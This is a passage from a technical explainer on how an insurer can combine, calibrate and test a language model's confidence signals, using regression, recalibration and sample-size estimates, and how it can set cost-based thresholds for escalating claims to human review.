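Calibrated inputs are not enough to make the pool calibrated. Dawid and colleagues found joint distributions under which a formula based on log odds is correct. In their main example, two signals follow normal distributions with the same spread for right and wrong answers but different averages. Let ρ be the correlation between the signals among right answers, and equally among wrong ones. If both signals are equally informative, the correct formula is

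log odds(*q*) = [log odds(*p*₁) + log odds(*p*₂)] / (1 + ρ) − [(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)] × log odds(base rate)

When ρ = 0, each signal has a weight of 1 and the formula is the addition rule. The weights fall to one half, as in the equally weighted logarithmic pool, only when ρ = 1. In that case the two calibrated scores are always equal, so combining them adds no information.

In all their examples, a formula without a base-rate term was coherent only if at least one source added nothing to the other. They called this "unexpected and somewhat unsettling" and conjectured that it holds more generally. For the insurer, this means a standard logarithmic pool of two calibrated, useful signals will usually be too close to the base rate, as their plain average is.

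Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, reaches a similar conclusion. Weights that add up to 1 implicitly assume that the signals are as redundant as possible, so the results are cautious. Giving every signal a weight of 1 assumes that the signals are independent and can produce overconfidence.

When one signal is more informative than the other, the correct weight for the weaker one can be negative. Suppose the averages for right and wrong answers are twice as far apart for the first signal as for the second, and ρ is 0.6. The formula from Dawid and colleagues then gives the first signal a weight of 1.09, the second −0.31 and the base rate 0.22. The second signal mostly reflects errors it shares with the first, so a high value suggests that the first is too high. At ρ = 0.5, the second signal's weight would be zero.

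### Independence given the outcome

Signals can come from separate observations and still fail the condition for adding. Neyman describes a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two forecasters each see a different flip today and predict tomorrow's flip. If both flips were heads, each forecaster says 2/3. The right combined answer is 3/4, but the addition rule gives 4/5.

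The rule overshoots because today's flips are independent given the coin's bias, but not given tomorrow's result. In the earlier example with a fair coin and a two-headed one, 4/5 was correct because the forecasters were predicting which coin it was.

Many signals about a language model's answer resemble those flips because they reflect how difficult the case is and don't detect the error. Suppose half of an insurer's claims are easy and half are hard, and the model's recommendations are right for 90% of the easy claims and 50% of the hard ones. A signal rates 80% of easy claims and 20% of hard ones as easy. Recommendations on the claims it rates as easy are right 82% of the time. If three such signals, independent given the difficulty, all rate a claim as easy, the addition rule gives a probability of 0.95 that the recommendation is right. The true probability is 0.89, and no number of these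 signals could raise it above 0.90, the model's accuracy on easy claims.

### A signal that repeats another

Adding log odds works worst when the second signal copies the first. For example, a developer might ask for confidence as a percentage and then as a label in the same reply, and treat the two as separate evidence. The table uses the same 1,000 claims, with a base rate of 0.50, and shows what happens when both signals give 0.80, depending on where the second one comes from.

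| Second signal | Claims with two scores of 0.80 | Share right | Weights of ½ | Weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent given the outcome | 340 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| A copy on a random half of the claims | 420 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Always a copy | 500 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Each formula gives the same result in every row because the scores are the same. When the second signal is an exact copy of the first, the addition rule gives 0.94 for recommendations that are right 80% of the time, and an insurer with a threshold of 0.90 would escalate none of the 500. Ten copies would give 0.999999. In the middle row, the correct weight is about 0.65 for each signal.

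### How many independent signals a set is worth

Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, identifies dependence between experts as the main difficulty in combining their assessments. He shows that *m* dependent experts are worth the same as *k* independent ones, where *k* is at most *m*. He gives *k* exactly in some cases and only lower and upper bounds in others.

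Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had studied the same problem for numerical estimates. When every pair of *n* sources has the same correlation ρ, their formula for the equivalent number of independent sources is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Kahn derives the same expression for log odds. In his model of *n* equally good, calibrated sources, the difference between each source's log odds and the base rate's should have a weight of 1 / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

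| Correlation | Three signals | Ten signals | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The correlation has to be measured separately among right answers and among wrong answers, because two good signals are correlated overall when both track the truth. The independent signals in the 1,000 claims have an overall correlation of 0.36 but zero correlation within each group.

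Kahn tested the consequences on simulated data, with ten calibrated sources and correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. The addition rule did as well as the best methods at zero correlation, but its logarithmic score fell steeply as the correlation and the number of sources rose. Linear pools were clearly worse than the best methods at low correlations but matched them at 0.5.

The next table applies his weights to the insurer's scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.90, as if all three were calibrated and equally informative signals.

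| Correlation | Base rate 0.50 | Base rate 0.75 | Base rate 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.947 | 0.912 | 0.857 |
| Close to 1 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

All nine results pass the insurer's threshold of 0.75, but with a threshold of 0.90 the decision would depend on two quantities that don't appear in the scores.

### Signals from a single model

Human experts' judgments are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. If their errors were correlated to the same degree, the thirteen were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the correlation between two experts rises when they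 weigh the same information in similar ways and falls when their judgments contain more random error.

An assistant's stated confidence, the agreement among its runs and its own rating of a claim's clarity all come from the same network reading the same file, so they should share many of their errors. An insurer would have to measure how many. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the three signals are worth 1.2 independent ones, and adding seven more would hardly change that.

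A low correlation between two signals does not guarantee that either adds useful evidence. Ghosh and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confidence stated as a number and confidence stated as a label. If random error explains the weak correlation, each signal will be close to the base rate once recalibrated, and adding it will barely change the score.

A source adds more when it works differently from the others. Simon French, in his comment on the paper by Dawid and colleagues, pointed to a joint European and American study of how pollutants spread through the atmosphere, in which combining models built on different physics improved accuracy.

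## Fitting the combination to labelled cases

Every formula so far fixes in advance how much each score counts. An insurer with enough closed claims can instead look up whether the assistant's recommendations were right and use the answers to estimate

P(right | confidence, completeness, clarity)

The scores are now predictors, so they don't have to be probabilities or share a scale. A count of missing documents would work as well as a completeness score.

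### A regression on the scores

The insurer can do this with logistic regression, as Joren and colleagues did to combine confidence with sufficiency. Suppose it fits a regression to its three scores and gets these coefficients, which are invented:

log odds = 0.8 + 0.4 × log odds(confidence) − 1.5 × (1 − completeness) − 0.8 × (1 − clarity)

For the claim with scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.90, the terms are:

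| Term | Calculation | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Confidence | 0.4 × 2.20 | 0.88 |
| Completeness | −1.5 × 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Clarity | −0.8 × 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Total | | 1.30 |

Log odds of 1.30 correspond to a probability of 0.786, so the claim passes the threshold of 0.75.

The software finds the coefficients by maximum likelihood. Each candidate set of coefficients gives every past claim a probability *p* that the recommendation was right. The software adds up the natural logarithm of *p* for each claim where the recommendation was right and of 1 − *p* for each claim where it was wrong, and searches for the coefficients with the highest total. This claim would add −0.24 if the recommendation was right and −1.54 if it was wrong.

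The coefficient of 0.4 corrects for overconfidence. For a complete and clear claim, a stated confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.84 and 0.99 becomes 0.93, while stated confidences below about 0.79 increase. As in the logarithmic pool, a stated confidence of 1 needs a cap, such as 0.99. The formula also allows for residual accuracy. For a clear claim with a stated confidence of 0.90 and no documents, it gives 0.54, whereas the product gives 0. That 0.54 is an extrapolation if the insurer has hardly any such claims on record.

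Replacing the completeness score with one yes-or-no variable for each document would let a missing police report count for more than a missing duplicate receipt. A signal that adds no predictive value gets a coefficient near zero, as the sufficiency label did for Gemma on Musique.

Fitting the regression with and without a signal shows whether that signal improves the prediction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) makes this comparison with token probabilities and stated confidence, and stated confidence improved the prediction. However, the regression predicted whether the model would later endorse its own answer, which a model can do even when the answer is wrong.

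### Testing the product

Taking logarithms turns the insurer's original formula into a sum:

log(score) = log(confidence) + log(completeness) + log(clarity)

This is a special case of another regression, with the logarithm of the probability on the left instead of the log odds:

log P(right) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ log(confidence) + *b*₂ log(completeness) + *b*₃ log(clarity)

The product sets *b*₀ to 0 and the other three coefficients to 1. Labelled claims can test those values. If *b*₂ is 1, recommendations on claims with four of five documents should be right 80% as often as recommendations on complete claims with the same confidence and clarity. Under the invented regression above, the missing document lowers the probability of being right only from 0.832 to 0.786, a ratio of 0.94, which corresponds to a *b*₂ of about 0.26.

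An insurer that has kept only the final score can still run a coarser test. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022), the researchers check medical risk scores by fitting

log odds(right) = *a* + *b* × log odds(score)

The calibration slope, *b*, is 1 for calibrated scores and below 1 for scores that are too extreme. The calibration intercept is the value of *a* when *b* is held at 1, and it is positive if the scores are too low on average. The product, 0.648, has log odds of 0.61. If every score were too low by as much as this one, the intercept would be 1.30 − 0.61 = 0.69.

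### Recalibrating a finished score

The same equation can correct a score as well as test it. Platt scaling is a logistic regression with the score as its only predictor. John Platt designed it in 1999 for classifiers whose output can be any number. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) recommends using the log odds of the score when scores are already probabilities, because Platt's original version cannot leave a perfectly calibrated score unchanged. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.8, a product of 0.648 becomes 0.80. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that sets *a* to 0 and fits only *b*.

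Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. Suppose four equally large groups of claims have scores of 0.50, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.80, and the recommendations were right 60%, 72%, 68% and 88% of the time. Accuracy falls between the two middle groups, so the method merges them and gives both their average accuracy, 70%. The result is a step function, which can follow any rising shape but needs more data than Platt scaling.

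Neither method improves the ranking. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) applied Platt scaling to a score for Mistral 7B's answers to trivia questions. The ECE fell from 0.044 to 0.010 and the AUROC stayed at 0.621. For GPT-4 the AUROC also stayed the same, but the ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.232, so a fitted correction can make calibration worse on new cases.

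Recalibration also can't recover a distinction that the product has erased. Take two clear claims:

| | Confidence | Documents | Product | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 0.96 | 3 of 5 | 0.576 | 0.81 |
| Claim B | 0.72 | 4 of 5 | 0.576 | 0.71 |

Any function of the product gives both claims the same number. If the two kinds of claim are equally common and the regression's estimates for them are correct, the best such number is 0.76, and both claims pass the threshold, whereas claim B does not pass under the regression.

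In Murphy's decomposition of the squared error, recalibration can remove only the miscalibration part. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) splits the rest into noise in the outcomes and information missing from the score. In the paper's example, every answer has a score of 0.9, 80% are right, and the wrong ones all confuse minutes with hours. Changing the score to 0.8 calibrates it perfectly and lowers the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. Knowing which questions invite that confusion could remove the remaining 0.16.

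So the insurer should store the separate scores, even if staff only ever see the combined one.

### A fitted combination for content moderation

*LLM Performance Predictors*, by Or Bachar and colleagues at the company Zefr and two Israeli universities, is the closest published test of such a combination. A language model decides whether a post falls under a category such as violence. It answers with a single digit for yes, no, inconclusive evidence or inconclusive definition, the last meaning that the policy doesn't settle the case. A second model then predicts whether the decision is right from:

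- token probabilities for the digit, including the highest probability, the gap between the top two and the spread over the top five;
- stated confidence, as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five bands from very low to very high;
- two flags, one for inconclusive evidence and one for an inconclusive definition.

When the model answers "inconclusive", the system keeps that flag but prompts the model again, allowing only yes or no, so that there is a decision to grade.

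The second model is a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. That helps when signals overlap, as several measures computed from the same token probabilities do. Platt scaling or isotonic regression then turns the ridge regression's output into a probability.

Bachar and colleagues tested seven language models on a public set of 1,680 English texts and nine on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The table compares the AUROC of the combination with that of the best of three single signals, all based on token probabilities.

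| Model | Texts, single | Texts, combined | Videos, single | Videos, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.857 | 0.898 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.828 | 0.863 | 0.625 | 0.664 |
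| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 0.748 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | – | – | 0.708 | 0.707 |

On texts, the combination ranked answers better for every model, though the gain for GPT-4o was negligible. On videos, it ranked them better for three models and worse for six, mostly by small margins. Each video test set had only 45 wrong answers, which gives these figures a standard error of roughly 0.03. The video data also had only about 800 training cases, compared with about 3,500 for the texts.

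Bachar and colleagues also report costs, assuming that a review costs 64% as much as a missed error. For GPT-4o mini on texts, the combination reduced the cost from $132 with the best single signal to $38, and escalations from 331 to 148. On videos, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.2 gained nothing from the combination. It cost more with Qwen3-32B ($47) and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ($45) than trusting every answer ($42).

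The dollar figures overstate the savings from escalation because the cost formula credits each caught error twice. It leaves the error out of the cost of missed errors, then subtracts the error's cost again. For GPT-4o mini on texts, trusting every answer costs $127 for 135 errors, or $0.94 each, so a review costs about $0.60. The reported cost of $38 implies that the combination caught about 95 errors. Without the double credit, the 40 missed errors and 148 reviews cost about $127, the same as trusting every answer. The best single signal costs about $229 on the same basis, far more than the combination.

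Bachar and colleagues then removed one group of signals at a time. For most models, removing the token probabilities raised costs the most, as calculated by the same formula. Removing stated confidence raised them by roughly 5–15%. The flags appeared in fewer than 5% of cases but made a visible difference for the two Flash-Lite models. All three groups therefore seem to carry some separate information. The comparison doesn't include stated confidence on its own or any fixed formula, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from fitting the weights and how much from having more signals.

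The paper calls the resulting probabilities calibrated but gives no ECE, Brier score or other measure of calibration, and there is also a reason to doubt the claim.

### Resampling and the base rate

The language models gave the right answer for 80–90% of the videos. Bachar and colleagues discarded some of these right answers before fitting the regression, so that it had a more even mix of right and wrong ones. This lowers the regression's estimates of how likely an answer is to be right, because those estimates reflect the share of right answers in the data used to fit it.

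Suppose the insurer has 1,000 labelled claims, with 800 right recommendations, and keeps all 200 wrong ones but only a random 200 of the right ones. Keeping a quarter of the right ones divides the odds of being right by 4. A claim with a true probability of 0.786 has odds of 3.67, which become 0.92, and the regression reports 0.48. The ranking survives, but a threshold of 0.75 now means something quite different. The correction that Phelps and colleagues describe reverses the division. With π for the share of right cases kept, it is

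true log odds = fitted log odds − log π

Here that adds log 4, or 1.39, to the intercept.

The correction is exact only if the discarded cases were a random sample. Bachar and colleagues also used Tomek links, a method that removes common cases that closely resemble rare ones, so the remaining right answers were no longer typical. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports a similar failure with SMOTE, which balances the data by inventing new rare cases between existing ones. The base-rate correction worsened the ECE slightly, from 0.090 to 0.096, and only isotonic regression repaired it. A Platt or isotonic step can fix the shift only if it is fitted on data with the real mix of cases.

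Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured how class balancing distorts the probabilities from models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They fitted the models on 2,695 patients, about a fifth of whom had a malignant tumour. The calibration intercept was 0.06 with the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after three kinds of balancing. With an intercept of −1.50, a stated risk of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of about 18%. Discrimination hardly changed, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.80. Moving the threshold instead gave the same trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms without distorting the probabilities. Balancing also distorted the probabilities from ridge regression, the method used in the moderation system.

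*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) summarises simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration could not always undo the damage either. The review also found that none of the 71 empirical studies it examined included a measure of calibration. The insurer can avoid the problem by fitting the regression on claims in their natural proportions.

### Combinations made without labels

Labels are expensive, so several methods are designed to avoid them. BSDetector, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes, combines agreement among samples with the model's assessment of its own answer. It identified wrong answers from GPT-3 and ChatGPT better than the alternatives its developers tried. This result shows that the combined score can rank answers, but without labelled outcomes we can't tell how often answers with a given score are correct.

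Zhao and Liu (2025), in *Automated Quality Assessment for LLM-Based Complex Qualitative Coding*, used labelled documents to set the weights in a score that they say needs no additional human annotation. The score is for checking how language models classify documents. Five models classify each document, and the score rises with their average confidence and falls with their disagreement. Zhao and Liu chose the weights that maximised the correlation with accuracy, and they appear to have measured the result on the same documents.

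Their equal-weight results are the fairer test of a method without labels. The table gives correlations with accuracy, with the sign of disagreement reversed.

| Task | Confidence only | Disagreement only | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 US Supreme Court cases | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 645 political articles | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 medical transcripts | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

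Equal weights performed nearly as well as the fitted ones, which supports using a plain average when there are no labels. On the medical transcripts, equal weights did slightly worse than disagreement alone. The fitted weights varied a lot. Disagreement had nearly four times the weight of confidence on medical transcripts, but less than half its weight on political articles.

The medical results also show why a score needs checking against outcomes. Zhao and Liu divided the transcripts into three tiers by score. The models classified 86% of the top tier correctly, 33% of the middle tier and 57% of the bottom tier. Under their procedure, people check 95% of the bottom tier but only 60% of the middle tier, where the models were wrong more often.

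Abbasli and colleagues score each factual statement in an answer by taking a weighted average of how often it recurs across samples and a verification score. They used labelled questions to tune the weights where they could. On trivia questions, the best weight for recurrence was 0.3 for Mistral 7B, 0.7 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. An insurer that borrowed one model's weight for another would need labelled cases to tell whether it was wrong.

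Other methods use existing labels from another source. Dey and colleagues train a probe on labelled questions of one kind, apply it to unlabelled questions of another kind, and fit an isotonic curve to the probe's predictions as if they were outcomes. The probe can be wrong about individual answers, as long as its errors average out among answers with the same score. Checking this requires labels from the new kind of question.

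*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) corrects a model's confidence by comparing it with a better-calibrated reference model. Developers usually choose the reference based on what they know about the model family. If they have to verify the choice, they need labels, and one of the paper's calculations puts the number at 750, about 7.7% of a set of 9,741. With that many labels, the insurer could fit a small regression of its own.

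### Calibration within groups

A fitted score can pass an overall calibration test and still be wrong for every group of claims. The assistant that stated 0.90 for all 1,000 claims had an ECE of zero, although it was right on 95% of the complete files and 70% of the incomplete ones. An insurer that requires 75% accuracy and relies on the stated 0.90 would automate the incomplete claims too, even though they fall below its requirement.

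Laya is a model that chooses among options supplied by the user and gives each a probability. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested it on 1,065 synthetic questions labelled by another language model. The overall expected calibration error (ECE) was a tolerable 0.073, but Laya was overconfident on questions with 12 options (average confidence 0.95, 72% right) and underconfident on questions with three to five (average confidence 0.63, 69% right). Averaged over the groups, the ECE was 0.143. Fitting a single temperature to all the questions raised the overall ECE to 0.173, because the two groups needed opposite corrections. Fitting a separate temperature to each group lowered the group average to 0.073.

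The insurer can run the same test by sorting claims into a few levels of completeness and clarity and comparing the average score with the share of correct answers in each group. Small groups make this harder, because chance alone can produce a large ECE even when the score is perfectly calibrated. Khan and Misri simulated how large it could get. The limit was about 0.05 for their group of 681 questions and 0.20 for a group of 25, so an ECE of 0.15 in the smaller group could be due to chance.

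Logistic regression automatically calibrates its average probability for some groups of claims. At the maximum-likelihood solution, the errors *Y* − *p* add up to zero over all the claims used for fitting, and over those with any given yes-or-no variable in the formula set to 1. If "police report missing" is one of the variables, the average probability for claims with a missing report equals the share that were right. This guarantee covers only the claims used for fitting, and a ridge penalty weakens it. It also doesn't cover combinations, such as a missing report and an unclear description, unless the formula has a variable for the combination.

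Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within many overlapping groups at once. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a version for language models in which the model answers yes-or-no questions about each case, and the answers define the groups.

### How many labelled cases

The uncertainty in a measured share sets a minimum. If the true share is *p*, measuring it to within ±*m* with 95% confidence takes about

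*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

At the insurer's threshold of 0.75, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires 289 labelled claims that score close to the threshold, and a margin of 10 requires 73. If a tenth of all claims score that close, the insurer must label about 2,900 claims for the narrower margin and 730 for the wider. Testing three levels of completeness separately would multiply both numbers by at least three.

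Wrong answers are usually harder to collect than right ones. A common rule of thumb in medicine is to have at least 100 cases with each outcome to estimate a calibration slope, and at least 200 to draw a calibration curve. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, collecting 200 wrong recommendations takes about 2,000 labelled claims.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, prefer to calculate the sample size for each evaluation. They calculate that checking a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate requires 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate. They also simulated samples of 100 patients with a perfectly calibrated model. Among patients with a predicted risk of 0.9, the measured risk varied between samples from about 0.6 to 1. An insurer with 100 labelled claims could therefore find a serious error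 where there is none, or miss a real one.

A formula with few coefficients takes fewer labelled cases to fit than to check. In Khan and Misri's tests, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, came close to its best performance with 10 labelled questions per group. Platt scaling needed about 20 and isotonic regression about 80. With 320 per group, Platt scaling did best.

*Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* lists three criteria that medical statisticians use for a regression on several signals: the coefficients must not be much too large, the apparent fit must not be much better than the true fit, and the estimate of the overall base rate must be precise. The formula above covers the last criterion, and estimating a base rate of 0.80 to within 5 points takes 246 claims. The first two depend on the number of coefficients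 in the regression, which *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* notes can exceed the number of signals. For example, stated confidence in five bands is one signal but takes four coefficients. A few hundred claims is a reasonable start for fitting the insurer's four-number formula, though it would leave few for testing it.

The labelled claims must also come from the whole range of scores. Once a rule is running, people check only the escalated claims, so the insurer doesn't learn whether the recommendations it accepted were correct. It has to review a random sample of the passed claims too, to avoid biasing the estimate.

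### When the model, prompt or mix of cases changes

The simplest change is a new base rate. Suppose a new model is right on 90% of claims instead of 80%, and the signals have the same distributions as before among right recommendations and among wrong ones. The odds of being right go from 4 to 9, so the insurer only needs to add log(9/4), or 0.81, to the intercept. For the claim in the example, the estimated probability that the recommendation is right rises from 0.786 to 0.89. Estimating one intercept takes far fewer labels than refitting everything.

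A new model usually changes the signals, though. If it states a confidence of 0.99 where the old one stated 0.90, the coefficient on confidence is wrong too. A new prompt can have the same effect, and one like Mohammadi's would also require a different coefficient on completeness.

Khan and Misri measured how well a fitted correction works on data that differs from the data used to fit it. They fitted separate temperatures for 33 versions of Laya. The correction reduced the error for 31 versions on questions drawn from the same pool, but for only 21 on a whole set of questions left out of the fitting. Corrections fitted on clean text kept 63% of their benefit under the worst text distortion tested. Khan and Misri also cite earlier work on a triage model whose ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40 as its data changed over time.

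When the model or prompt changes, the insurer should therefore label a fresh sample of claims and check the old formula on it before deciding whether to refit. A new fit on a small sample can easily be worse than the formula it replaces. Dey and colleagues guard against this by treating the comparison as a series of bets. The stake starts at 1. Each labelled case multiplies it by a number above 1 if the new score had the smaller squared error, and below 1 if the old score did. The insurer switches only if the stake ends at 20 or more, which has at most a 5% chance of happening if the new score is really no better. In 43% of their trials, this method adopted a score that did better on held-out cases, compared with 15% for an older statistical bound. In most trials, there was still too little evidence to switch.

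## Setting the escalation threshold

Instead of setting its threshold at the accuracy it wants, the insurer can work it out from what errors and reviews cost.

### The cost rule

Let *w* be the cost of acting on a wrong recommendation and *r* the cost of a review, and suppose for now that reviewers never make mistakes. If a recommendation has probability *p* of being right, acting on it costs (1 − *p*)*w* on average and escalating it costs *r*. Acting is at least as cheap when

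(1 − *p*)*w* ≤ *r*, which means *p* ≥ 1 − *r*/*w*

If a wrong decision costs 200 euros and a review costs 50, the threshold is 1 − 50/200, or 0.75. The regression in the previous section gave a probability of 0.786 that the decision on the example claim was correct. Acting on that decision without a review costs 0.214 × 200, or 42.80 euros on average, which is 7.20 less than a review.

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of a review and the cost of an error. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.90. In the content-moderation study, a review costs 64% as much as a missed error, so the threshold is only 0.36. An insurer may need two thresholds. If a wrongful refusal costs 500 euros in complaints and legal fees, the threshold is 0.90 for a recommendation to refuse but still 0.75 for a recommendation to pay.

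DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that 1 − *r*/*w* is the only threshold that minimizes the expected cost if the estimates are calibrated. They also prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the cost. If every estimate is too high by 0.10, a rule with a threshold of 0.75 acts whenever the true probability is above 0.65.

Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0.50 and 1. With correct estimates, the insurer's average cost is 37.50 euros per claim. A bias of 0.10 in the estimates adds 2 euros to that average, and a bias of 0.20 adds 8. Small biases add little because acting and escalating cost almost the same for claims near the threshold. The product of the insurer's scores is usually too low, so the insurer pays for unnecessary reviews.

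### Reviewers who can be wrong

Many analyses assume a perfect reviewer. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025), for example, assumes an expert who answers every question instantly and correctly. If the reviewer is right with probability *h*, escalating costs *r* + (1 − *h*)*w*, and the rule becomes

*p* ≥ *h* − *r*/*w*

With *h* = 0.95 and the same costs as before, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.70.

Reviewers may also do worse on escalated cases than on others. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, used language models to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, and had the models abstain when they were not confident. Several people then judged the same pairs. On average, 90.2% of them chose the majority answer when the models had judged the pair, compared with 81.5% when the models had abstained. An insurer that measures its reviewers' accuracy on ordinary claims will probably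 overestimate *h* for the escalated ones.

Many reviews don't change the model's decision. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts checked the 40 items on which a model was least confident and confirmed its decision on 35. If the experts were always right, the 40 reviews caught five errors, so they were worthwhile only if catching one error is worth at least eight reviews. Low confidence still seemed to be a useful signal, since the experts confirmed the model's decision on all 24 items they checked at random.

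When there are too few reviewers to check every doubtful case, the riskiest cases are not always the best ones to review (*Risk Is Not Review Value*, 2026). Suppose the assistant is right about one claim with probability 0.60 and a reviewer with probability 0.65. For another claim, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.98. The first claim is riskier, but review raises the probability of getting it right by only 0.05, compared with 0.18 for the second.

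A backlog also lowers the threshold, because each new case delays the others. If the delay raises the real cost of a review from 50 to 80 euros, the threshold for a perfect reviewer drops to 0.60. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system in which escalated questions join a queue for experts. The system learns how accurate the model is at each level of stated confidence, but only from the questions that experts have finished answering.

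### Different responses to different problems

A missing document can make both the model and the reviewer less accurate. In an earlier example, the assistant decided 90% of claims correctly when it had all the information and 70% when the accident date was missing. A reviewer with the same file doesn't know the date either. Suppose she decides 75% of these claims correctly, and writing to the claimant for the date costs 10 euros, including the cost of the delay.

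| Response | Calculation | Expected cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.30 × 200 | 60 |
| Review the file as it is | 50 + 0.25 × 200 | 100 |
| Ask for the date, then act | 10 + 0.10 × 200 | 30 |

The rule for a perfect reviewer would escalate these claims because 0.70 is below 0.75, but escalation is the most expensive response. Asking for the date is the cheapest option if the request costs less than 40 euros. A reviewer could ask for the date herself, but an automatic request doesn't take up her time.

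An unclear rule, such as the bicycle policy that doesn't mention electric scooters, needs a policy decision. If 40 claims depend on the rule, reviewing each one separately costs 2,000 euros and may produce conflicting results. One policy decision would settle all 40 claims and later ones.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) builds this kind of choice into an AI agent by separating uncertainty about what the user wants from the uncertainty that would remain if the goal were clear. The agent then asks the user, looks for evidence or acts. With this approach, the insurer would check the completeness and clarity flags before comparing any score with a threshold, and would send a reviewer only the claims that are complete and clear but difficult.

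The ambiguity and completeness flags may need different kinds of check. According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, so a model has a chance to notice them. Missing facts about a case leave no sign in the text, and a model may assume a value without saying so and answer with confidence. This is a good reason to compare the file with a fixed list of required documents, which doesn't rely on the model to notice the gap.

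### Calibration or ranking

The cost rule needs a calibrated score because it compares the score directly with 1 − *r*/*w*. With enough labelled claims, an insurer can use an uncalibrated score and find the threshold by testing different values. For each possible threshold, the insurer adds up *r* for every claim the rule would escalate and *w* for every wrong recommendation it would let through, then keeps the threshold with the lowest total. For the ten imaginary claims with inflated scores, a threshold of 0.90 costs 200 euros (four reviews), while 0.75 lets through all four errors and costs 800 euros.

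This search uses only how the combined score ranks the cases, and any strictly increasing transformation preserves that ranking. The insurer would therefore get the same decisions whether it tuned the threshold on the product of its three scores, the logarithm of the product or the geometric mean.

The arithmetic average is different because it can put claims in another order:

| | Confidence | Completeness | Clarity | Product | Average |
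|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim C | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.475 | 0.817 |
| Claim D | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.512 | 0.800 |

If the threshold lets only one of these claims through, it will be D under the product and C under the average. Tuning the threshold can't change which claim ranks higher, so the choice of formula still matters. The invented regression from the previous section gives C a probability of 0.77 and D 0.71, the same order as the average, but only labelled claims can show which order is right.

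A calibrated score is also easier to keep using when costs change. If the cost of an error rises from 200 to 500 euros, the cost rule gives a new threshold of 0.90 without another search through the labelled claims, which a tuned threshold would require.

Some models' confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right, or is even higher for wrong answers. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 tasks and asked them whether they would keep or withdraw each answer and whether they would bet on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all tasks and on 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about. DeepSeek-R1 mostly kept wrong answers and withdrew right ones. It was right on 85.3% of all tasks but on only 11.3% of the 10% it was most confident about.

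Reversing DeepSeek-R1's score would have raised its AUROC from 0.03 to 0.97, so a company with labelled cases could have found this and used the reversed score. A company without labels would have accepted wrong answers automatically and escalated correct ones.

### When the model decides whether to escalate

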